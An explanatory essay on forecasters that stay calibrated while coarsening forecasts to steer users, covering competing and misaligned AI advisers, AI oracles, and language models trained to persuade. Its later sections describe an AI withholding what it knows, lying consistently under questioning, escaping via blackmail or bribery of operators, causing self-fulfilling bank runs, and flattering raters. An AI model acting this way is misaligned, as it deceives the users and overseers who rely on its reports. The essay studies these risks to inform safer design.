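Until recently, the methods that needed the least data produced randomized forecasts. Noarov and Roth object that randomized forecasts complicate audits and can differ for two identical people. They show that deterministic forecasts can achieve both multicalibration and omniprediction with about the same amount of data. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already done this for omniprediction with proper losses, by training one rule for each threshold and then reconciling the rules. If some cases pass the rule for a user who acts at 0.7 but fail the rule for a user who acts at 0.5, their method checks how often such cases succeeded and sets the forecast accordingly.

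Banning randomness would not stop the forecaster in the main example, who tosses a coin for each weak proposal, because real proposals differ in many irrelevant details that can replace the coin. For example, the forecaster could give 0.6 to weak proposals with an even reference number and 0.2 to those with an odd one. The ban would work if all strong proposals were identical and all weak ones were identical. The forecaster could then only tell the truth or announce 0.5 for everything, and the investor would decline everything at 0.5. Noarov and Roth similarly observe that an honest forecaster's random choices can be fixed in advance without harm when no single case is common.

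Checking someone else's forecasts can be harder than producing good ones. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, estimating a given forecaster's multicalibration error is NP-hard even approximately, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Yet his method efficiently learns multicalibrated forecasts for the same classes. The difficulty disappears for a stronger condition, swap multicalibration, because the auditor can pick a different group at each forecast and so can search for the worst group one forecast at a time.

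An auditor who cares only about users' payoffs can test omniprediction directly. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that, apart from a technical condition on ties, a forecaster always does worst on the proper loss of a user with two actions and a single threshold. For forecasts rounded to the nearest 1%, and a class that allows adding a constant to any rule, checking 100 thresholds is enough to find the worst shortfall to within 0.01. For each threshold, the auditor finds the best rule in the class and compares its payoff with what the forecasts earned. The test requires solving only ordinary learning problems, but it can't detect shortfalls against rules outside the class.

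### One forecast for everyone, or one for each user

Omniprediction describes a forecaster that publishes a single number for all its users. Gibbs and Tibshirani have in mind government agencies that issue weather and epidemic forecasts to the public. A forecaster that speaks to each user privately could choose a different set of calibrated forecasts for each one.

Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster earns 1 each time a user acts on a proposal. If it publishes one forecast q, a share q of the users act. Coarsening gains the forecaster nothing, as with the user who invests in proportion to the forecast, and users act in half of all decisions.

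With private forecasts, it can deal with each user separately. It tells everyone with a threshold of up to 0.5 that each proposal has a 50% chance, and they always act. A user with a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.8 hears exactly t as often as calibration allows, which is 0.3/(t − 0.2) of the time. Those with higher thresholds never act. Averaged over all users, the share of decisions to act is

0.5 + 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.71.

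The forecaster therefore gets 71% instead of 50%, and no user does better than he would with the base rate alone. Each set of forecasts passes omniprediction against constant rules. A public forecast that holds one user to his guaranteed minimum usually leaves others above theirs. For example, a user who gains p − 0.4 by acting averages 0.15 per proposal under the coarse forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2, compared with 0.1 under the base rate and 0.2 under the true probabilities.

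But publishing only makes the forecaster indifferent here. If even a few users have a threshold of exactly 0.6, coarse forecasts win the forecaster commissions from them and lose none from the other users. A more realistic crowd has thresholds scattered around some typical value. Tang and colleagues extend their algorithm to users who choose partly at random but are more likely to choose better actions, and the same curve can describe a crowd with scattered thresholds. Suppose the thresholds scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Truthful forecasts then lead to funding in 44.9% of decisions. The forecaster's best strategy is to announce about 0.75 for the strong proposals and one in eleven weak ones, which raises this to 45.4%. A public forecast therefore protects users much better when their thresholds differ enough than when many of them share one.

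A public forecaster can also treat users differently if those users see different cases. Suppose the investor's payoff only has to reach 0.125 on average over two regions of equal size. The forecaster can add a quarter of the weak proposals to the strong ones in the north and half of them in the south. It earns the same commission as before, but the investor's payoff is 0.25 in the north and 0 in the south, where a local investor would do better by relying on his own judgement. *Panprediction* prevents this by requiring the guarantee to hold for many tasks as well as many losses, where a task could be one region's proposals.

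Private forecasts are less safe for the forecaster if its users talk to each other. Suppose it forecasts separately for the investor and for a colleague who acts only on forecasts of at least 0.7. Out of every 100 proposals, it gives the investor a forecast of 0.6 for 75, and gives the colleague a forecast of 0.7 for 60, made up of all the strong proposals and ten weak ones. If the colleague's 60 are all among the investor's 75, the two can compare forecasts and find the 15 proposals for which the investor was told 0.6 and the colleague 0.2. Their combined records would show that only a fifth of these succeed. By declining them, the investor would raise his payoff from 0 to 0.3.

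## Can rival forecasters or follow-up questions reveal what was left out?

The investor and his colleague found weak proposals by comparing the forecasts that one forecaster had tailored to each person. A user who gets a single set of coarse forecasts has nothing to compare it with, but he could find a second forecaster or ask the first follow-up questions.

### Rivals that only read the forecasts

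A rival who knows nothing about the proposals and sees only the forecaster's numbers and the outcomes can still use calibeating. This method, from Foster and Hart, replaces each forecast with the success rate so far among proposals that received that forecast.

The rival would do slightly better if it knew in advance the final success rate at each forecast. Using the average so far instead adds at most 1/i to its total penalty the i-th time a forecast appears, and the sum of these additions grows only logarithmically. If the forecaster uses m different numbers, the rival's Brier score after t proposals is at most m(ln t + 1)/t worse than it would have been with the final rates. For two numbers and 1,000 proposals, this bound is 0.016.

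This works well against the extreme forecaster, which announced 1 for strong proposals and 0 for weak ones. The rival's score approaches 0.16, and its improvement on the forecaster's 0.20 equals the forecaster's calibration error. The coarse forecaster has no calibration error, so the rival ends up repeating the forecasts it was given and gains nothing.

A rival with its own information can do better, even if it knows less than the forecaster. Suppose it can tell strong proposals from weak ones three quarters of the time, like the investor with his own judgement. If it used only that judgement, it would forecast 0.65 or 0.35 and score about 0.228, which is worse than the coarse forecasts. But if it sorts proposals by both the coarse forecast and its own judgement, and announces the success rate of each combination, it scores about 0.206.

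Foster and Hart extend calibeating to several forecasters by treating each combination of forecasts as a single forecast. In the long run, the result scores at least as well as each forecaster would after correction. It can score much better, depending on how the forecasters' groups overlap. If two forecasters each announce 0.6 for all the strong proposals and half of the weak ones, either one's forecast alone has no value to the user.

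| Weak proposals that the other forecaster puts at 0.6 | Brier score from combining | Share he funds | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same half | 0.22 | 75% | 0 |
| A half chosen by independent coin tosses | 0.196 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| The opposite half | 0.16 | 50% | 0.5 |

If two forecasters give 0.6 to opposite halves of the weak proposals, every weak proposal gets a 0.2 from one of them, and the user can identify them all. If each forecaster chooses by independent coin tosses, a quarter of the weak proposals get 0.6 from both. Each extra independent forecaster halves the number of weak proposals that get 0.6 from every forecaster, so n forecasters give the user 0.5 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.47 with five. But copies of the same model, or models that choose the weak proposals by the same rule, are no better than one.

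Learning the success rate of every combination also takes data. Ten forecasters who each use two numbers have 1,024 possible combinations, and under Foster and Hart's bound, it then takes about a million proposals to get the error down to 0.016. They also give a more complex method with a smaller error. In this example, the user only needs to decline whenever anyone says 0.2.

### Rivals with opposed interests

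These calculations hold the forecasts fixed, but a forecaster that knows the user also reads rival forecasts may choose a different one. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies several senders who choose their signals simultaneously and a receiver who sees them all. Each sender can add any information about the state to what the others reveal, but can't remove any. A set of signals is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no sender gains by changing its own signal, only if no sender wants to reveal more.

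They turn this into a test that uses the string from the persuasion section. With two or more senders, a distribution of beliefs is an equilibrium exactly when the string over each sender's payoff plot touches the plot at each of those beliefs. For a forecaster paid when the user acts, the string touches the plot at 0.2 and from 0.6 upwards. If two forecasters earn this commission, the coarse forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 pass the test for both, so adding a rival doesn't change the forecasts.

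Truthful forecasts are also an equilibrium, because once one forecaster reveals everything, the other can't undo it. This is always true with two or more senders, even if they would all prefer to reveal nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica find this prediction unappealing and point out that when one equilibrium is more informative than another, every sender likes the less informative one at least as well. Two forecasters on the same commission would therefore both prefer the coarse forecasts.

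If the rival earns a commission whenever the user declines, the user can't be left with only the coarse forecasts, because the rival would gain by pointing out the 25 weak proposals among the 75 forecast at 0.6. It could gain even more by identifying just one of the strong proposals. The other 74 would then have an average success rate of only 59.7%, so the user would decline all of them.

The same reasoning applies to any two forecasters with opposed commissions and a user with two actions. If the user funds a group containing proposals he would decline with more information, the rival gains by identifying them. If he declines a group containing proposals he would fund with more information, the original forecaster gains by identifying those. In equilibrium, he therefore makes the same decisions as he would with truthful forecasts. Some merging can remain, but it doesn't hurt him. In the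 example with true conditional probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both forecasters may leave the bottom two merged at 0.35, because he would decline both anyway.

Forecasters with opposed interests don't always reveal what was left out. Suppose the user invests in proportion to the forecast, and one forecaster earns a commission on the money he invests while the other earns one on the money he keeps. Calibration fixes the average forecast at the base rate, and each forecaster's average payoff depends only on that average, so neither gains by revealing anything. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to announce the base rate every time.

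Partial opposition may not help either. Suppose both forecasters earn 1 when the user acts, but one also gains b and the other loses b. If b is below 1, both still want the user to act, and the coarse forecasts remain an equilibrium. If b is above 1, only truthful forecasts are an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that making two senders' interests more opposed in this way never adds equilibria, but the example shows that it may not remove any until the conflict is large.

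The rival must also be able to reveal what the forecaster left out. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition has an ambiguous effect on disclosure in general, and identifies a condition on the available signals that determines when it can be relied on. The condition holds in the paper's model of rich signals, where each sender alone can bring about any outcome more informative than what the others reveal. A rival that is right only three quarters of the time can't do this. If it shares its judgement openly, the user is in the same position as when he had such a judgement himself, and a forecaster that expects this leaves him with about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

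### Several misaligned AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a person can get the benefit of a perfectly aligned AI by consulting several misaligned ones. The systems all have the same information, and their designers fix in advance how each will respond in any conversation, for example by deploying a model with fixed weights. For every user action a and outcome y, the user has a payoff u(a, y) and each system i has its own payoff Uᵢ(a, y).

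The main condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and outcome y.

The convex hull of the systems' payoff functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition is that the user's payoff function lies within ε of this hull, apart from a constant. No single system needs a payoff function close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

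In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each with an objective that rewards good treatment for the patient but also favours one company's drugs. If every drug has one manufacturer and every manufacturer has an AI in the market, exactly one AI is biased towards each drug. If the biases are equally strong, the average bias is the same whatever the doctor prescribes, so the constant absorbs it and ε is zero.

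In one version of the model, the user evaluates all the systems and then relies only on the one that serves him best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium he gets at least

U* − 2ε,

where U* is what he would get from a perfectly aligned system. To see why, suppose he gets less.

1. Any of the systems could switch to the behaviour of a perfectly aligned one, and the user would then choose it.
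2. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise either.
3. But the switch would raise the user's payoff by more than 2ε. Because the weighted average stays within ε of his payoff both before and after, it would have to rise too, which contradicts step 2.

The same bound holds if he consults all the systems together, provided that an aligned system could lead him to his best action.

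In the main example, suppose two forecasters both value the user's payoff as much as their own, but one earns a commission when he acts and the other when he declines. The average of their payoffs is his payoff plus half a commission, whatever he does, so ε is zero and he gets the full 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Forecasters that care only about their opposed commissions don't meet it, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether proposals succeed, but Gentzkow and Kamenica's argument implies that they still reveal everything he needs.

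Collina and colleagues also give a result for a user who sometimes picks a worse action by mistake and who honestly reports, in each round of conversation, how good each action looks so far. This result needs a further condition on how the user's information relates to the systems', and its bound is too loose to be practical. For two actions, an estimation error of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, their formulas require about 60 trillion rounds.

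Consulting several systems isn't enough to reveal what was left out if each system ignores the others. In another courtroom example, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her payoff equals the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's payoffs. The prosecutor thinks he is her only source and reveals nothing, because she would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer gives the same report for the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones, and she acquits that group. With both sources, she averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without evidence. Full information would give her 2.

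### How far does the evidence go?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on language models. In one experiment, a model scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a person's values, then under 100 rephrasings of that prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. When they compared models' film ratings with average human ratings, the reduction was about 71%. Simple averaging did worse than the best single model on the films, so the choice of weights matters. They also found that combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

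These results show that different models' errors partly cancel out. But the theorem requires the error to be small for every action and outcome, while the experiments measured average error. The "person" in the ethics experiment was also a language model, and the 100 systems were deliberate variations on it.

In another test, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff was never below the bound, and in most cases it rose considerably when a second AI joined the first. These calculations assume ideal strategic players with given payoffs, and they don't test whether real systems would behave that way. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games.

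If designers try to match each system's payoff to the user's and miss in random directions, the errors cancel out across enough systems. With two actions, two outcomes and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* requires about 254 independent systems for a 95% chance that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.1 of the user's for every combination of action and outcome. A well-chosen weighted average could need fewer systems.

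But adding more systems doesn't cancel a bias that they all share. Suppose every forecaster values the user's payoff as much as its own and also gains β whenever he acts. Every weighted average has the same bias, so ε is β/2 and the guaranteed payoff falls by β. In the main example, the guaranteed payoff reaches 0 when β is 0.5. The forecasters would still tell the truth at that point, because each weak proposal they get him to fund lowers his payoff by 2. When β is above 2, however, they can all give the coarse forecasts in equilibrium, and a hundred of them then leave the user with 0, just as one would. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* notes that its single-sender model has no competitive force.

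The model assumes that a system benefits from the user's action even when he got his advice elsewhere. If instead only the forecaster he chooses earns the commission, rivals with the same bias can still help him. A forecaster that leaves 24 weak proposals in the group at 0.6 earns him slightly more than one that leaves 25, so it wins his business and earns 74 commissions instead of none. Another can then win him over by leaving 23, and so on until the forecasts are truthful. This only requires the user to compare what he earned, or would have earned, by following each forecaster. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* doesn't cover this case, but *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies a related one, in which senders with their own proposals compete for one receiver's patronage. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and in the limit they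 disclose everything.

### Follow-up questions

A user with only one forecaster can still ask it several related questions and check that the answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, if the forecaster says 0.6 for a proposal, the user can ask how likely the proposal is to be strong.

The forecaster knows the answer, but it can reply as though it knew only that the proposal belongs to the group of 75. Fifty of those are strong, so it says two thirds. Asked how likely success would be if the proposal were strong or weak, it says 0.8 or 0.2. These answers fit the original forecast, since

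(2/3) × 0.8 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.6.

If he asks how likely the proposal is to be strong given that it succeeds, the forecaster answers (2/3) × 0.8 / 0.6 = 8/9.

The forecaster can answer any other question the same way, by giving the probability for a proposal drawn at random from the group. These answers are calibrated, and because they all come from a single probability distribution, they can't contradict each other, however many questions he asks. An honest forecaster whose assistant had told it only which group the proposal was in would give exactly the same answers, so any coherence check that fails one forecaster must also fail the other.

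Questions make it harder for the forecaster to avoid plain lies. If the user asks whether the forecaster can tell strong proposals from weak ones, it has to say no to keep up the pretence. That answer is false but consistent with all its others.

The forecaster also has to answer consistently. If it tosses a new coin each time he asks about a weak proposal, he can ask several times and decline if he ever hears 0.2. Asking n times is then equivalent to consulting n forecasters who toss independent coins. To prevent this, the forecaster has to remember its answer or use a fixed rule to decide which weak proposals get 0.2, and it has to recognise a reworded question about the same proposal.

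A user with some judgement of his own can gain from follow-up questions even if the forecaster keeps to its coarse group. After hearing 0.6, he can ask how likely success is if the proposal looks strong to him, and how likely if it looks weak. If the forecaster knows how accurate his judgement is, he can learn from the answers to fund only the proposals that look strong, which earns him 0.25 without keeping a record of his own. But he should ask for the forecast before sharing his judgement, because a forecaster that hears it first can adapt its coarsening to it and leave him with only 0.125.

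### Comparing answers to different people

A forecaster's answers to different people can reveal more than answers to one person. If two users give a forecaster the same information at the same time and ask about the same proposal, an honest forecaster gives both the same probability. If one hears 0.6 and the other 0.2, at least one answer isn't the forecaster's true conditional probability, and the users can learn this by comparing answers before they see any outcome. A calibration check would need a long record to show this. But the users must rule out innocent causes, such as new information that arrived between the questions or a different description of the proposal.

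A single user can exploit tailored forecasts by overstating his threshold. If the forecaster asks users for their thresholds and believes the answers, the investor, whose threshold is 0.6, can say he acts only at 0.79 or above. The forecaster can then add less than one weak proposal to the 50 strong ones, because a whole one would bring the success rate below 0.79. The investor makes about 0.48 per proposal, compared with 0 if he tells the truth.

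The forecaster can avoid both problems by choosing one coarse grouping and using it for everyone. It then loses the extra commissions from tailoring, but users who compare its answers will find no differences.

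## Would an AI oracle have reason to coarsen its answers?

The forecaster in the main example coarsens because it earns a commission. An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, earns nothing when someone acts on its answers, so it has no obvious reason to do the same. But developers shape a model's answers through training and their choice of which model to release. If either process favours coarse answers over truthful ones, the oracle has a reason to coarsen in the sense that matters to its users, whether or not it has goals.

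### What the argument needs

An oracle would steer its users as the forecaster does if four conditions held:

1. It knows more than it says.
2. What users do with its answers shapes the answers it gives.
3. It can predict how users will respond.
4. Users take its numbers at face value.

Oracles will usually have private knowledge, because people consult them about things they can't work out themselves, but it is harder to show that an oracle is withholding some of it. A model that gives 0.6 to both the strong proposals and half of the weak ones may be hiding the difference, or it may never have learned to tell those proposals apart. Training that rewarded commissions and penalized miscalibration could produce either kind of model, since it wouldn't reward learning a distinction that reduces sales. The model's 0.6 might then be sincere, like that of the forecaster whose assistant sorts the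 proposals, but the user would lose just as much.

To predict users' responses, an oracle must know roughly where their thresholds lie, which it can learn by watching them. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a receiver whose belief moves only a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, and a sender who doesn't know that fraction.

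Suppose the investor moves only halfway from the base rate to the forecast. With a base rate of 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 brings him to a belief of 0.6, so he funds at forecasts of 0.7 and above. A forecaster can find this point by starting with high forecasts and lowering them in small steps. Starting high is better because a forecast slightly too high means a few fewer projects are funded, while one slightly too low means none in the group are. Pan and colleagues prove that with suitable steps, the forecaster's total loss from not knowing how far the user moves grows only like log log T over T rounds. Between a thousand rounds and a million, log log T rises from about 1.9 to 2.6. Their model assumes that the user's habit never changes and that his actions reveal his choices without noise.

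Once the forecaster has learned that the investor discounts its forecasts, it announces 0.7 for all the strong proposals and a fifth of the weak ones. The investor funds 60% of the proposals and makes 0.3 on average, compared with 0 if he doesn't discount. If he moved his belief only a third of the way to the forecast, nothing below 0.8 would persuade him, and the forecaster would have to tell the truth. If he moved it any less than that, he would never fund anything.

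If training rewards the oracle for users' actions, the training process can find the users' thresholds by trial and error, so the oracle doesn't have to learn them itself.

As the main example showed, suspicion alone doesn't help a user who has only a calibrated forecast to go on. He needs some knowledge of his own, or a competing AI system whose interests differ from the oracle's. He is worse off if the oracle answers in words, because nobody can check whether "likely" is calibrated without first agreeing on the probability it stands for.

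### Where a stake in users' actions could come from

The remaining condition, that users' actions shape the answers, is the one most open to dispute. Developers often fine-tune language models on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this rewards a model for its effect on the people who rate it. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, as an effect already visible.

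Whether ratings lead to coarsening depends on when people give them. If the investor rates each forecast in proportion to what it eventually earned him, the oracle shares his interests and does best by telling the truth. If he rates it immediately and likes hearing that a proposal is worth funding, his approval rewards the oracle as a commission would. Training on engagement has a similar effect when vague answers keep people asking, as they did for the financial platform.

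A company can also openly give its system a commercial aim. Pan and colleagues describe an online marketplace that sends merchants a fraud-risk score for each order. The merchant decides whether to ship the order or ask the buyer for more verification. Verification costs the merchant money, while the marketplace also cares about buyers' trust in the whole site, so it may want more checks than the merchant does. Coarse scores could lead merchants to check more orders, and buyers might benefit.

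Developers could accidentally give a model a stake in users' decisions when they choose which finished model to release. Suppose two models have nearly the same Brier score and a company releases the one whose users buy more. In the earlier example with true conditionals of 0.5 and 0.7, a model that announces 0.6 for everything scores 0.01 worse than a truthful one. The company would need about 370 test cases for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and about 38,000 if the conditionals were 0.59 and 0.61. The difference in sales shows up much sooner, because users of the coarse model fund every proposal and users of the truthful one fund half.

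Selection of this kind is weak, though, because picking one of 16 models supplies at most four bits of information. It can favour a coarse model that happens to be among the candidates, but it can't build an elaborate pattern of forecasts around users' thresholds. It would be stronger if the company repeated it over many generations, each developed from the previous generation's winner.

### The older worry about oracles

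People who wrote about oracles before language models became common worried about a more dramatic problem, that an oracle might escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an AI that can affect the world only through its answers, and point out that a sufficiently capable one could use them to trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it. They deliberately model the worst case, in which at least one possible answer leads to the oracle's escape, escape brings the highest reward, and so the oracle gives that answer.

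Their main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Each time someone asks it a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. For an answer o to a question about a quantity F, its reward is

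R = I × S(F, o),

where S is the score and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since only unread answers can earn anything, the oracle gains nothing from readers' reactions. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

The same device removes the oracle's reason to coarsen its answers. The investor's funding decision doesn't affect the reward, and giving strong and weak proposals the same forecast lowers the expected score on erased answers. But the automatic system still has to learn the outcome when an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

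The investor might therefore have to fund the erased proposals to see how they turn out. He would lose an average of 0.5 on each and forgo the 0.5 that truthful forecasts would have earned him. At an erasure rate of 1%, this costs him 0.01 per proposal, far less than the 0.5 he loses to coarse forecasts. The bigger problem may be a lack of data, because the oracle learns from only one case in a hundred.

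Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to help it escape, but it doesn't prevent coarsening. The forecaster in the main example needs only two answers, 0.6 and 0.2, and both would be on any such list.

### Can designers reward an oracle for telling everything?

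Persuasion theory takes the sender's payoff as given, but the designers of an AI choose its reward. They could list the possible states of the world and penalize the AI heavily for not saying which one holds. On this view, the hard problem is making the AI answer truthfully, which Bayesian persuasion doesn't address because it assumes signals are honest.

Such a penalty works against an oracle that refuses to answer, but the coarse forecaster always gives a number. To penalize a forecast of 0.6, the designers would have to know that the oracle could have forecast 0.2, and they can't learn that from its record. Their list of states would also have to distinguish strong proposals from weak ones. An oracle that knows more than its designers may rely on distinctions they have never thought of.

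A strictly proper score partly solves this, because it penalizes an oracle whenever it gives the same forecast for cases with different true conditional probabilities, even if nobody notices. The designers still have to keep other rewards from outweighing the score. Bengio and colleagues propose a way to exclude rewards for the consequences of the oracle's answers.

Their design, called Scientist AI, contains a Predictor that gives probabilities for statements about the world. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. They define honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which means that the answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any preference about their effects. The coarse forecaster is calibrated but strategic, so it isn't honest by this definition.

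Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. A measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. Most text becomes a record that someone said something, so a broker's brochure would become "the broker wrote that this proposal is sound". The Predictor then has to explain why the broker wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the proposal is sound. This is supposed to stop the Predictor from simply imitating people, including people who are trying to persuade someone.

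The training loss is zero only when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior, so merging cases with different posterior probabilities always raises it. Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training step that rewards, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. This ban includes choosing among saved versions of the model, so neither approval nor selection can favor coarse answers for their effects. Developers may record the consequences of past answers as ordinary facts in a later dataset, but may not use them to judge the Predictor that gave those answers.

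The design therefore removes one of the four conditions, the influence of users' actions on the answers, but leaves the other three. The Predictor may know far more than its users, it must be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, and people are meant to be able to rely on its numbers.

Real training stops short of zero loss, so Bengio and colleagues also need a reason to think that an imperfect Predictor won't be dangerous. They group all possible Predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most

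C × R.

If, say, one Predictor in a million is dangerous (R) and training raises that share at most a hundredfold (C), the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many errors that fit together, which rarely happens by chance, and that C should be small because nothing in training points towards harm. The bound is a theorem, but the claims that R and C are small rest on assumptions and informal arguments. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the answers, and they give only a list of requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims.

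This argument fits coarsening less well than it fits catastrophes. Announcing 0.6 for both kinds of proposal, instead of 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other, requires no coordination. A Predictor that has learned too little to separate the two kinds will do it by default, and Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such mistakes. The investor still benefits from the ban on consequences, because the mistakes are not targeted at his threshold, and untargeted mistakes usually harm a user much less.

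A company could also still coarsen the forecasts for commercial reasons. Separate code, called the scaffold, selects which predictions to release, and the guarantee doesn't cover people who put an honest Predictor to harmful use. The company could take the true 0.8 and 0.2 from the Predictor and have the scaffold announce 0.6 for half of the weak proposals. An auditor could find that rule by reading the code, which is easier than finding it in a network's weights, but the investor would see only the announced number.

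Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and they accept that a model might hold beliefs it can't put into words. A component called the Explainer has to state the facts behind a forecast, such as whether a proposal is strong, and training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. That should catch many false explanations, but not the coarse forecaster, whose answers to follow-up questions are all consistent. Only its worse fit to the data would count against it.

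### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper score can itself give an oracle a stake in what users do, if the forecast affects the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces p, the probability of a run becomes

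f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which holds here at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An AI that always announces 10% for banks like this one is calibrated, and so is one that always announces 90%. In the main example, calibration required the average forecast to equal the base rate. Here the base rate depends on the forecasts, so the AI can choose whether runs are rare or frequent without withholding anything or failing a calibration test.

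The table gives the expected Brier score for some of its options. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that cares only about its Brier score would forecast a bank run with 100% probability, and the forecast would largely cause the run. Its score would improve more from making the outcome predictable than it would worsen from overstating the probability by 5.4 points. A strict calibration test would rule out the 100% forecast, but the AI would still have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

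Other scores have the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper score, a forecast that isn't self-fulfilling can score better than the only one that is. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using the quadratic score, which is equivalent to Brier's. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

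For yes/no events, designers can choose a score whose best forecasts come as close as desired to self-fulfilling ones, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the outcome. But such a score makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

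A different training method avoids this preference. The developers hold the probability that results from a forecast fixed while they adjust the forecast to match it, then recalculate the probability and repeat. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The AI ends up honest, but its starting forecast determines what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold choose among self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, so that someone can at least favor the forecast that keeps the bank open.

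A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. This forecast isn't chosen to influence readers, but their reactions can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 25. When investors do see it, a company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have earned 6, the network forecasts 6, investors react, and the company earns 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5.

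### Language models trained to persuade

Experiments on language models show some of what happens when training rewards persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), one model tries to persuade another to support a given claim. The claims come from four collections of human arguments and debates. The receiving model states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table shows the average shift in position over 475 test cases, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver.

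| Persuading model | Shift after one message | Shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The receiver matters at least as much as the persuader. For example, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations to check that the receiver was a reasonable stand-in for a person. They report that its changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size.

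They also trained a smaller Llama model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The reward was based on how far the model shifted the receiver's beliefs. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved against Mistral-7B, a receiver not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67. A reward that depends on users' reactions can therefore teach a model something general about how to persuade them.

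It is much less clear whether the models persuade by choosing what to reveal. Cheng and You used the similarity between a model's successive messages as a proxy for how much information each one revealed, and found that larger models varied their messages more. But two messages can differ in wording and convey the same information. The models also had no fixed body of evidence to draw on, so the experiment can't distinguish leaving out information from making it up.

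*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting with fixed evidence, based on 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a list of the evidence on record. A Qwen model plays the prosecutor, and another model plays a juror who states a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

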